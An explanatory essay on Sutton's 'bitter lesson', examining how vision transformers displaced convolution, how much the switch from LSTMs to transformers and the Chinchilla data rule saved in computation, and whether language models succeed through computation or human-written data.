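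One reader replied under the post that both men were right, since learned filters had beaten SIFT but researchers still needed to find knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, thought the two camps were confusing a metric with a goal. Researchers had taken up chess because they believed winning required human-like intelligence, and then machines won without it. In vision, Bailey noted, the metric and the goal are the same, because people want systems that detect objects and can test directly whether they do. That makes vision a good place to check Brooks's claims.

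### Removing convolution

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) soon tested his claim directly by applying the transformer, originally developed for language, to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. In each layer, every patch then takes in information from all the others, in proportions that depend on their contents. Opposite corners of an image can therefore affect each other in the first layer, whereas small filters need many layers to connect them.

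The network's design still uses some knowledge about images. It cuts the image into square patches, which draws on knowledge of the image's layout and makes the method computationally feasible. Comparing every pixel with every other would mean 2.5 billion pairs per layer, while comparing patches means about 38,000. The network also processes each patch with the same weights, as convolution does. It mainly gives up locality, the restriction that each convolutional layer combines only nearby parts of the image.

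The Vision Transformer learned some spatial structure from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the network no information about position, it scored 61.4% on an ImageNet test with five labelled examples per class. Numbering the image patches in a single sequence raised this to 64.2%, and giving each patch a row and column instead produced 64.0%. Building in the rows and columns did not improve the score because the network had already learned them.

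The amount of data mattered much more. The researchers trained the same designs on three collections and then measured accuracy on ImageNet.

| Training images | Smaller transformer (86 million weights) | Larger transformer (307 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million (Google's in-house JFT) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

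On the smallest collection, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. Without strong measures against overfitting, both scored a few points below similarly sized ResNets, the residual convolutional networks that AlphaGo Zero's designers borrowed. On the largest collection, transformers overtook ResNets. To find where the order changed, the researchers also trained on random subsets of JFT. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of about the same speed, but with 90 million it did better. A larger pair showed the same reversal.

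The transformer needed more training data than the ResNets, but with enough data it also needed two to four times less computation to reach the same average accuracy over five datasets. On ImageNet, a transformer reached 87.1% with 1,567 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), while a ResNet needed 3,306 to reach 87.2%. Brooks had expected removing convolution to increase the computation needed for training by orders of magnitude. He would have been right about fully connected layers, but he did not allow for a new design that drops most of the assumption behind convolution and is still practical to train.

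The experiment also included hybrids, which put a convolutional network in front of a transformer. A small hybrid scored 84.9% with 106 exaFLOPs, while a plain transformer needed 224 exaFLOPs to reach 84.2%, so at that size the convolutional front end cut the computation by more than half. At about 1,600 exaFLOPs, the hybrid and the plain transformer both scored 87.1%, so the front end no longer saved computation.

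### Convolutional networks catch up

Those ResNets were modified versions of a 2016 design, so the comparison mixed the effect of convolution with the effect of an older architecture. Two later studies used newer convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which matched or beat Swin Transformers of similar size when both had trained on a large dataset. Swin Transformers limit attention to local windows, which restores some of the locality that the first vision transformer had dropped.

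Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks called NFNets at a much larger scale, using about 4 billion labelled images and up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Their best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet. They estimate that published transformers would need about 120,000 core-hours on the same chips to reach 90.2% and 280,000 to reach 90.45%. The comparison is approximate because the transformers were trained on an earlier version of the image collection and the NFNets were tuned for this type of chip. NFNets lose some of their advantage on other chips, which partly supports Brooks's point about hardware lock-in.

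In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning built-in assumptions. But with a better convolutional network, the results at scale were closer to equal. Convolution had stopped helping much, but there is little sign that it held the network back in the way Sutton's account of built-in knowledge would suggest.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless say that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", since data and computation mattered more than the choice between two very different architectures. They limit this to "sensibly designed" models, which are expressive enough and keep the training signal stable as it passes through the layers. Learning how to meet that condition in very deep networks took people years of work, which produced residual connections, among other things.

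### What leading vision models use now

Most leading vision models in 2025 and 2026 are transformers. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) connected 70 vision networks to three small language models and scored all 210 combinations on 11 benchmarks. The 20 best combinations all used transformers that had learned from images paired with text. But the 70 networks included only one ConvNeXt, so the result shows what developers now build and is not a controlled test of convolution. Smith and colleagues suggest that one practical reason for preferring transformers is that they can use similar components for images and other kinds of data.

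Convolution is still used where computing power is scarce. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer from Meta with 6.7 billion weights, and smaller networks trained to imitate it, including ConvNeXts for devices with limited resources. Two of the smaller networks, a ConvNeXt and a transformer, each use about 80 billion operations on a 512 × 512 image. The ConvNeXt scores 61.3% on ObjectNet, a test of recognising everyday objects, and the transformer scores 54.6%. The transformer is slightly better at marking out the regions of a scene, scoring 48.8 against 46.3 on a measure of overlap. The ConvNeXt has three times as many weights, so its lead on ObjectNet may not be due entirely to convolution. Researchers also still consider small convolutional networks for robots. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) tests one with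 5 million weights alongside transformers.

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, September 2025) still describes image labelling as relying on a convolutional front end. That was out of date for the leading models by then, but Brooks's other example holds up better. He points out that a camera delivers its pixels as a stream, and that engineers arrange them in a grid before any learning starts. Vision transformers still depend on that grid for their patches. DINOv3 also gives each patch explicit coordinates and adjusts attention according to the relative positions of two patches, so its designers put back some of the geometry that had proved unnecessary in the 2020 experiment. They also vary the scale of the coordinates during training to help the model handle images of different sizes and shapes.

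In 2019 he wrote that networks lacked colour constancy and needed it. That view doesn't fit easily with his 2025 essay, where he included colour constancy among the ideas that researchers had to get rid of for image labelling to succeed. He also agreed there that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical.

### Where the human work went

The need for labels was the strongest part of Brooks's case in 2019. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) still found that the most successful training in vision, unlike in language, relied on labelled images. DINOv3, a later model, learns strong visual features without labels, which is evidence against Brooks on this point. During training, it has to describe different crops of the same picture consistently and fill in the features of hidden patches.

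People still had to choose the images. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion from public Instagram posts. A program grouped them by similarity, using an earlier model's features, and sampled evenly from the groups to get 1.7 billion. The team then added images resembling those in selected datasets, along with some standard research collections. In a test with equally long training runs, this mixture beat the raw pool on every measure. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet, and from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Selecting data clearly improved the results a lot, but people mostly designed a procedure that a computer then applied to billions of images. That takes far less human effort per image than labelling, so Brooks was wrong to treat the two as equivalent.

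His point about architectures and training procedures has held up better. As the team trained its large model for longer, it kept improving at classifying whole images. After about 200,000 steps, though, it got worse at marking out objects within them, and eventually fell below its early level. More computation was damaging a skill that the developers wanted. They fixed this with a new term in the loss, which they call Gram anchoring:

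L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S holds the current model's features for one patch of an image, scaled to length one. X_G holds the features from an earlier copy of the model, saved before the decline. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches. The loss penalises differences between the two models' similarities but leaves the features themselves free to change. Adding this term improved the damaged skill within 10,000 steps. Other researchers had already used similar formulas to transfer artistic styles between images, but people still had to notice the problem, find its cause and decide what to preserve.

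Siméoni and colleagues also give a rare estimate of the computation used by their whole project, roughly 9 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Training the main model once took 61,440 GPU-hours, less than 1% of that total. The rest includes work such as training smaller models, so not all of it was a search for the recipe. Still, counting only the final run would miss most of the computation, so Brooks was right to insist on counting the total.

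The cost of training the model is spread over many uses. The team applied the same method to satellite images, changing little more than the colour normalisation and the length of training. Between them, the satellite model and the original set new records on 12 of 15 Earth-observation tasks. *UltraBench 2* (2026) uses smaller DINOv3 models as a general baseline for medical ultrasound. With hand-designed features, many of these uses would have needed new design work. Brooks's complaint about large companies still applies, since few organisations could gather 17 billion images, but others can now use the resulting models without paying for the training.

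### What convolution was worth

These experiments roughly measure the value of one piece of built-in knowledge. For the networks of 2020, convolution was worth building in with 9 million training images but not with 90 million. As a front end, it halved the computation at about 100 exaFLOPs but saved none at 1,600. The figures would differ for other networks, but convolution clearly became less useful as data and computation grew, as the soft reading of the bitter lesson predicts.

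An automated search could easily have missed the vision transformer. If it had ranked designs by training each on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, or even on 9 million, it would have preferred ResNets. Comparing results across several dataset sizes could have helped, because the ResNets' gains levelled off sooner as the data grew. The search space would also have had to include attention between image patches, which a search limited to the size and number of convolutional filters would never have reached. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got the idea from the transformer's success in language, and a research agent that reads widely might make the same connection.

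Cheaper computation alone would not have been enough to displace convolution. In 1989, the obvious way to avoid assuming locality was a fully connected network, with its billions of weights. In 2020, convolution lost its lead to an architecture that people had invented since 1989.

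## From recurrent networks to transformers: the value of one choice of method

The transformer architecture came from machine translation research at Google in 2017, where it replaced recurrent neural networks. Both learn from text instead of relying on grammar rules or a dictionary, so this was a choice between two general methods. Researchers have since estimated how much computation the switch saved, which roughly indicates how much such a choice can matter.

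### How an LSTM reads text

A language model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. A recurrent network does this by keeping a running summary of the text in a list of numbers called the hidden state.

1. It starts with an empty state, h₀.
2. It combines h₀ with the first token to compute h₁, and predicts the second token from h₁.
3. It combines h₁ with the second token to compute h₂, predicts the third token, and continues like this to the end of the text.

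The state has a fixed size, so everything the network will need later has to fit into the same few hundred or thousand numbers, and details from early in a text tend to fade. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, reduces this fading with a second list, the memory cell:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

Here c_t is the cell after token t, and g_t is new information from that token and the previous state. The gates f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. When f_t is near 1 and i_t is near 0, the cell's contents stay almost unchanged, so the cell can hold a useful detail for many steps.

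The gates help the network retain information, but it still has to process the text in order. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, h₃ depends on h₂, which depends on h₁, and the same is true when training traces errors back through the network. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps, one after another. Each step uses little of the capacity of a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once. Training on several texts at the same time uses more of that capacity, but the chip's memory limits how many it can process together.

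### How a transformer compares all positions at once

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. In their transformer, every token can draw information directly from every other token through an operation known as self-attention:

1. The network turns each token's list of numbers into three new lists, a query, a key and a value, using weights that it learns.
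2. It multiplies each token's query by every token's key. A high score means that the second token matters for interpreting the first.
3. It converts each token's scores into proportions that add up to one.
4. It gives each token the average of all the values, weighted by those proportions.

With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

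Softmax converts the scores into proportions, and dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing too large. In "the ball hit the window and it broke", the token "it" can take information directly from "window", however many words separate them. Each layer does this calculation several times in parallel with different weights, then passes the result at each position through a small feedforward network.

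Self-attention alone ignores word order, so the designers add a code for each token's position. They also block each position from attending to later tokens, since otherwise the network could copy the token it should predict. During training the whole text is available, so the transformer can compute its predictions for all positions at once. It loses this advantage when it generates new text, which it still does one token at a time.

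The drawback of self-attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. For n tokens, each with a list of d numbers, a self-attention layer needs on the order of n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². With 50 tokens and the original transformer's lists of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence. With 5,000 tokens, self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence. Translation systems in 2017 mostly handled single sentences, for which self-attention needed fewer operations and was easier to run in parallel.

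After twelve hours of training on eight graphics processors, the smaller of two transformers scored 27.3 on a standard English-to-German test, measured in BLEU, which rates overlap with human translations. The best earlier single model had scored 26.0 with six times the computation. On English to French, the smaller transformer scored below several earlier systems, but the larger one beat them all.

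### The hardware lottery

The transformer's training speed depends on chips that can do many calculations at once. Hooker (2020) uses the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Most of its parts existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran instructions largely in sequence and fetched data through a narrow channel, which made the matrix multiplications in a deep network impractically slow.

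In the 2000s researchers began training networks on GPUs, which engineers had developed for video games and animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to take advantage of this hardware. They knew of two common ways to score a pair of tokens, which required similar amounts of computation in theory. They chose multiplication because it could use highly optimised matrix code and was much faster in practice.

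This qualifies Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper. Parallel matrix multiplication became cheap, and LSTMs could not make full use of it. Whether a method "scales with computation" therefore depends partly on which kind of computation chipmakers supply. Their choices can also keep rival ideas from succeeding. Capsule networks, designed to fix weaknesses of convolution, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so few people will build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could similarly shut out text diffusion, another way to generate language. An automated search that ranks designs by how fast they train on today's chips would also favor designs that suit those chips.

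Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. There is some evidence that speed was not the only problem with LSTMs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text and compared models of equal size. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect if their summary of the earlier text was losing information.

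### Gains that depend on scale

To separate the value of an algorithm from the speed of a chip, researchers count arithmetic. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define compute-equivalent gain as a function of computation. If A is the old method and A′ the new one, the gain is the function f for which

A′ trained with C / f(C) operations performs as well as A trained with C operations.

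If f(C) is 3, the new method needs a third of the computation. Earlier studies usually gave each improvement a single number, as though f were constant. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether f is constant, measuring performance by pretraining loss, a language model's average error in predicting unseen text.

They began with small changes that researchers have made to language models, reversing one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million weights.

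| Change | Gain when tested alone |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Using the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position codes instead of the original ones | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, SwiGLU, instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

Multiplying the gains from separate changes suggested that a modern transformer would need 3.55 times less computation than one built roughly to the 2017 recipe, but the measured gain from combining them was 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a gain of 7.9×.

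That last comparison used a fairly easy target, a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that no model could get below about 1.9 on this text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Above that floor, loss falls along a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

with α at about 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more computation thus removes about 19% of a transformer's avoidable loss, but only 14% of an LSTM's. The difference compounds. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at 4.4 it needs 29 times as much. Extended to the training budgets of 2017, the curves put the gap at about 77×.

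The 2017 recipe has almost the same α as the modern one, 0.089, so the small changes between them reduce the computation needed by roughly the same factor at any scale. The gain from moving from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation.

### How to divide a budget between model and data

Gundlach and colleagues identify a second scale-dependent improvement, which involved no new architecture. The computation needed to train a transformer is approximately

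C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A laboratory with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded that most of any extra computation should go into larger models, with model size growing as C^0.73 and training data as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation. By that rule, ten times the computation calls for a model over five times larger but less than twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts at one to two tokens per weight.

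Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found instead that N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of C. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times as much text, about 20 tokens per weight. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and took much less compute to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have since replicated the finding that size and data should grow together.

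The earlier error came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had come down, and their results looked worse than they should have. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the best amount of data appeared to grow too slowly as budgets increased. Most of their runs also used much smaller models than Hoffmann and colleagues' runs did, many with fewer than 100 million weights.

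The mistake has almost no effect at small scale. The formula Gundlach and colleagues derive for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule gives about 1.0× at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8× at 10²¹ and 7× at 10²³. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the error had hardly mattered before then and finding it took a large set of expensive training runs.

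### Where the gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and account for a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. Successive gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and each change's share of the total logarithm is a reasonable measure of its contribution.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance of size and data | 352× | 72% |
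| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they count | about 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together make up

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 7.17 / 8.12 ≈ 0.88

or 88%. The last 12% consists of mixture-of-experts designs, which they put at 2× from other studies, and the small changes they tested themselves. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000×, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Even if other improvements account for all of that, the two changes would still make up about 72%.

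These figures count against the view that AI progress is mostly assembly. One new architecture contributed far more than all the tuning around it, as critics of Clark's argument might have guessed. The Chinchilla rule was a better setting rather than a conceptual discovery, but it too required people to question a rule that everyone was following.

The same figures also support the bitter lesson. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues account for might have amounted to only a 20× gain, less than the roughly 32× they expect from ten years of hardware improvement under Moore's law. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew to the equivalent of hundreds of times more computation only because laboratories kept spending more on computation, and this growth required no further discovery after 2017.

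How fast algorithms seem to improve depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs. Against ordinary transformers, the same series shows a constant 2× gain and no yearly improvement, assuming the benefit from mixture-of-experts does not change with scale. A forecast that treats the 63% as a steady supply of new ideas would be counting the switch from LSTMs to transformers many times.

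One can also express the transformer's value as time. Training budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a method that needs 352 times as much computation is

t = ln 352 / ln 4.1 ≈ 4.2 years

behind. That sounds modest for such an important invention. But the lag grows with the budget, and laboratories might not have increased their budgets so quickly if they had been getting an LSTM's returns. The calculation also leaves out the time that LSTMs waste on parallel chips, because it counts only arithmetic.

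### How firm the numbers are

The experiments were small, with transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs of at most 20.5 million. The 2023 figures therefore come from extending the curves to roughly 100,000 times more computation than the experiments used, and small errors in slope change those figures greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

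The comparison also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer LSTM of the kind available in 2012. They tuned its learning rate as carefully as the transformer's and confirmed that a second layer made it worse. But they acknowledge that people have spent years learning to scale transformers, and that similar effort might improve LSTMs. Their LSTM also learned from stretches of 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer used 128. This difference follows earlier practice but may have widened the gap.

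Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) strengthen this objection in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. Their xLSTM is a redesigned recurrent network that can process a text in parallel during training. They compared it with a standard transformer in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion weights. The xLSTM reached a lower loss at every compute budget. Because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the text's length, the same budget could train a larger xLSTM than transformer.

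That comparison has its own biases. Its authors include Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and several of them work for the company NXAI. Most runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute, and the transformer was an ordinary one without mixture-of-experts. Still, the runs went up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, far beyond those of Gundlach and colleagues. The 352× therefore measures what the field gained over the LSTMs it had in 2017, not the value of attention over every possible recurrent network, since people later made recurrence competitive.

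Pretraining loss is also a narrow measure of progress because it omits the gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which has greatly improved models at mathematics and programming. A commenter on an earlier version of the LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that such methods should count as efficiency gains, since they let a small model match a larger one that lacks them. Gundlach and colleagues also left out better training data, and their study stops in 2023, before the much faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026. The transformer's share of all progress in language models would be well below 72% if later methods contributed as much as it did.

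### What a small-scale search would have found

Suppose an automated search in 2017 could have tried only models with a few million weights. If a transformer had been among the candidates, the search would probably have picked it, because the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks was already several-fold at that size. But the results would have badly underestimated its advantage in larger models. The Chinchilla rule would have been much harder to find, because it has almost no benefit in models that small.

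The search might also have passed over a better idea for a worse one. If it tested two candidates at 10¹⁷ FLOP, one might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.9 at any scale, while the other cut it by only 1.2 at that scale but by twice as much with every tenfold increase in computation. The search would pick the first, although at 10²² FLOP the second would cut computation by a factor of 38. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may do worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones, like the vision transformer, which did worse with little data. Small improvements can still add up, as in the NanoGPT speedrun contest, but a search that keeps only the best small-scale results will favour them over methods that do better at large scale.

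The usual remedy is to test each candidate at several sizes, which can take little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs, which was enough to show that LSTMs and transformers follow different curves. A research agent could do the same for many candidates. But Kaplan and colleagues had also fitted curves to runs of many sizes. Their fits were excellent, yet a flaw in their setup misled several laboratories for about two years. An agent that reused one training schedule for every test would make the same mistake more quickly.

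Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion for automation. As budgets grow, researchers need less taste to recognise a scale-dependent improvement, because its effect is easier to see. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out in 2026, because it might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times. Mixture-of-experts may be another scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites one study that found about 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the gain still rising in both.

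This is a good argument that computation can replace some judgement in choosing between ideas. But the badly built transformer still has to be among the candidates, and a laboratory can afford only a few large tests.

### Was the transformer inevitable?

Many of the transformer's parts already existed. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for several years to help them translate long sentences. Others had used self-attention for reading comprehension and summarisation, and Vaswani and colleagues mention a few systems that used attention without recurrence. Residual connections came from image recognition. Several groups were also trying to get rid of step-by-step processing. ByteNet and ConvS2S used convolution to handle all positions in parallel, but the number of operations needed to carry a signal between two words grew with the distance between them, linearly in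 ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet. In a transformer, that number stayed constant.

The problem was well known, and at least two other designs had solved part of it, but they did not perform as well as the transformer. The smaller transformer beat ConvS2S on English-to-German translation by about two BLEU points with roughly a third of the computation.

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with proposing the method for scoring pairs of tokens and the use of several attention operations in parallel. Niki Parmar built and tested "countless model variants", and others spent long days on the software. The discovery thus combined one person's idea with a great deal of search.

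In *You Could've Invented Transformers* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen sketches a tutorial that would lead a student to the transformer one reasonable step at a time. It starts by counting which words follow each other, then represents words as lists of numbers so that evidence about one word also applies to similar words. Next it slides a small network along the text, widens the span the network covers, and makes how the network mixes tokens depend on the tokens themselves. Each step fixes a weakness of the previous one, and by the end the transformer seems almost obvious.

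Gwern calls this an "imaginary history" and says that the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error. Gwern describes the step from filters that adapt to their local input to queries, keys and values as the trickiest and far from obvious. Two of the intermediate steps, dynamic convolutions and a network called MLP-Mixer, appeared only after the transformer. The tutorial therefore shows that someone who already knows about the transformer can find a series of steps leading to it. It is weaker evidence that people in 2016 would soon have followed those steps.

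The debate on LessWrong has been about how AI progress generally works. The February 2026 post describes two schools of thought. One holds that people who take up a machine learning problem quickly get close to the best possible efficiency, apart from rare changes of paradigm. The other expects a huge stock of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. The post treats the history of language models as mild support for the first school because, by its estimate, the gains consist of the transformer itself and then perhaps another 10× from better learning algorithms since 2018. That figure includes several guesses, and the post's author admits to having no experience of training such models.

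If the first school is right, automating the ordinary work of improving transformers has limited value, because people had already come close to the best that transformers can do. Most of the remaining gain would have to come from new paradigms. The second school would expect automated researchers to do very well even without a new paradigm, by working through the possible improvements faster than people can.

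Forethought thinks the transformer could not have stayed undiscovered for long, and the evidence mostly favours that view. Several groups were working on the same bottleneck, the components were public, and removing the bottleneck would allow better use of GPUs. The later success of xLSTM suggests that there was more than one good solution. Some network that trained in parallel and retained information from distant words was therefore probably close to inevitable, though it might have arrived a few years later and looked quite different.

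A machine could also plausibly find an idea that several groups are close to. A research agent that had read the literature of 2016 would have had most of the component ideas, along with a clear problem with recurrence to solve and a reliable score to improve. It would still have had to think of removing the recurrent network instead of improving it, when nearly all the best systems had one.

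## Language models: computation, or human knowledge in the training text

The transformer architecture has no built-in knowledge of any particular language, but it learns from text full of human knowledge. Large language models are therefore the most disputed example in the argument over the bitter lesson.

### The case that they confirm it

For decades, programs that handled language relied on grammars and dictionaries compiled by experts, and on parsers, which break a sentence into its grammatical parts. A language model has none of these, but it learns grammar because grammar helps it predict text. After "the keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned how verbs agree with their subjects assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", so its loss is lower than that of a model that ranks "is" higher. Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. both found that loss also falls along a smooth curve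 as developers add computation.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says he was surprised that language models worked. He calls their success an amazing breakthrough because symbolic methods, which use explicit rules written by people, had always persisted in language. The speech researcher Frederick Jelinek had anticipated the change. Anna Rogers's ICLR Blogposts slides include his remark that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

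### Rogers's loophole

In her ICLR Blogposts essay, Rogers argues that language models work because of the scale of human data as well as computation. Sutton's bitter lesson is about researchers who use their own knowledge of a domain to design a system. It does not exclude knowledge that reaches the system through its training data, which Rogers calls a giant loophole.

She thinks readers were wrong to generalise from chess and Go. A game program can generate as much data as it needs and select which positions to learn from, and the results are all equally accurate. With text, someone has to write the data, developers can only use what exists, and its quality depends on why the author wrote it.

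Rogers also argues that developers now select this data so carefully that they are building in knowledge in another way. One of her examples is FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems for testing AI systems. She says that OpenAI had exclusive access to the problems when it reported its results, and that the test's creators had not disclosed this. But she doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and she mentions that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

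Her other example, the selection of training text, is stronger. Developers compare different selections and keep the one that gives the best scores on tests they chose in advance. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. The comparison is a little unfair, because a computer can do most of the selecting, as it did for DINOv3's images. But people still choose the tests, so they decide what the model should learn from the data.

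She doubts that this approach can ever cover everything, because patterns in language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common pattern occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one. If there are a million patterns, the thousand most common account for 52% of everything people write, but reaching 90% takes about 237,000. Each further gain needs far more text, and developers don't know which rare patterns their model has missed. A supporter of scaling could accept the arithmetic and reply that bigger models trained on more text do keep reaching rarer patterns, but that reply works only while there is more text to use.

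Sutton's 2019 essay gives some support to both sides. He included "learning on huge training sets" among the reasons deep learning won in speech recognition, and those sets were recordings of people, usually with transcripts that other people had typed. By that standard, language models confirm the lesson. But he ended by asking for agents that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a language model contains much of what people have discovered.

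### Text that was free and text that labs pay for

Sutton objected to built-in knowledge largely on economic grounds, because researchers' time grows far more slowly than computation. Web text mostly avoids this problem. People wrote it for their own purposes, so a laboratory could train on ten times as much without hiring ten times as many people. Laboratories could therefore increase their training text along with their computation, until they began to run out of text.

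AI developers now commission a growing amount of data from experts, which depends on human time. Hornstein and Weinberg describe firms that hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers (*Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*). At one of these firms, Handshake, annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

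The article *Feeding the machine* attributes most recent improvements to training techniques that use smaller datasets made by specialists in fields such as programming and finance. It cites industry insiders' rough guesses that laboratories spent over $10 billion on data in 2025, most of it from about five companies. At $100 an hour, that would pay 50,000 people to work full-time for a year. Some of the money goes to intermediary firms, but human labour on this scale is hard to reconcile with the idea that computation has made human knowledge unimportant.

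### Sutton's own answer

When Patel raised the question in September 2025, Sutton said that language models were clearly a way of using massive computation and also of putting in lots of human knowledge. He said that adding more of that knowledge keeps improving them, so "it feels good". His essay describes researchers feeling the same satisfaction shortly before their methods stop improving. He expects language models to reach the limits of their data and lose to systems that learn from experience, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

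Sutton held the same view in May 2026, when he told an audience at MIT that we will have to see whether an opposing approach supersedes language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The negative part of his verdict is therefore a forecast, and he gives no date for it.

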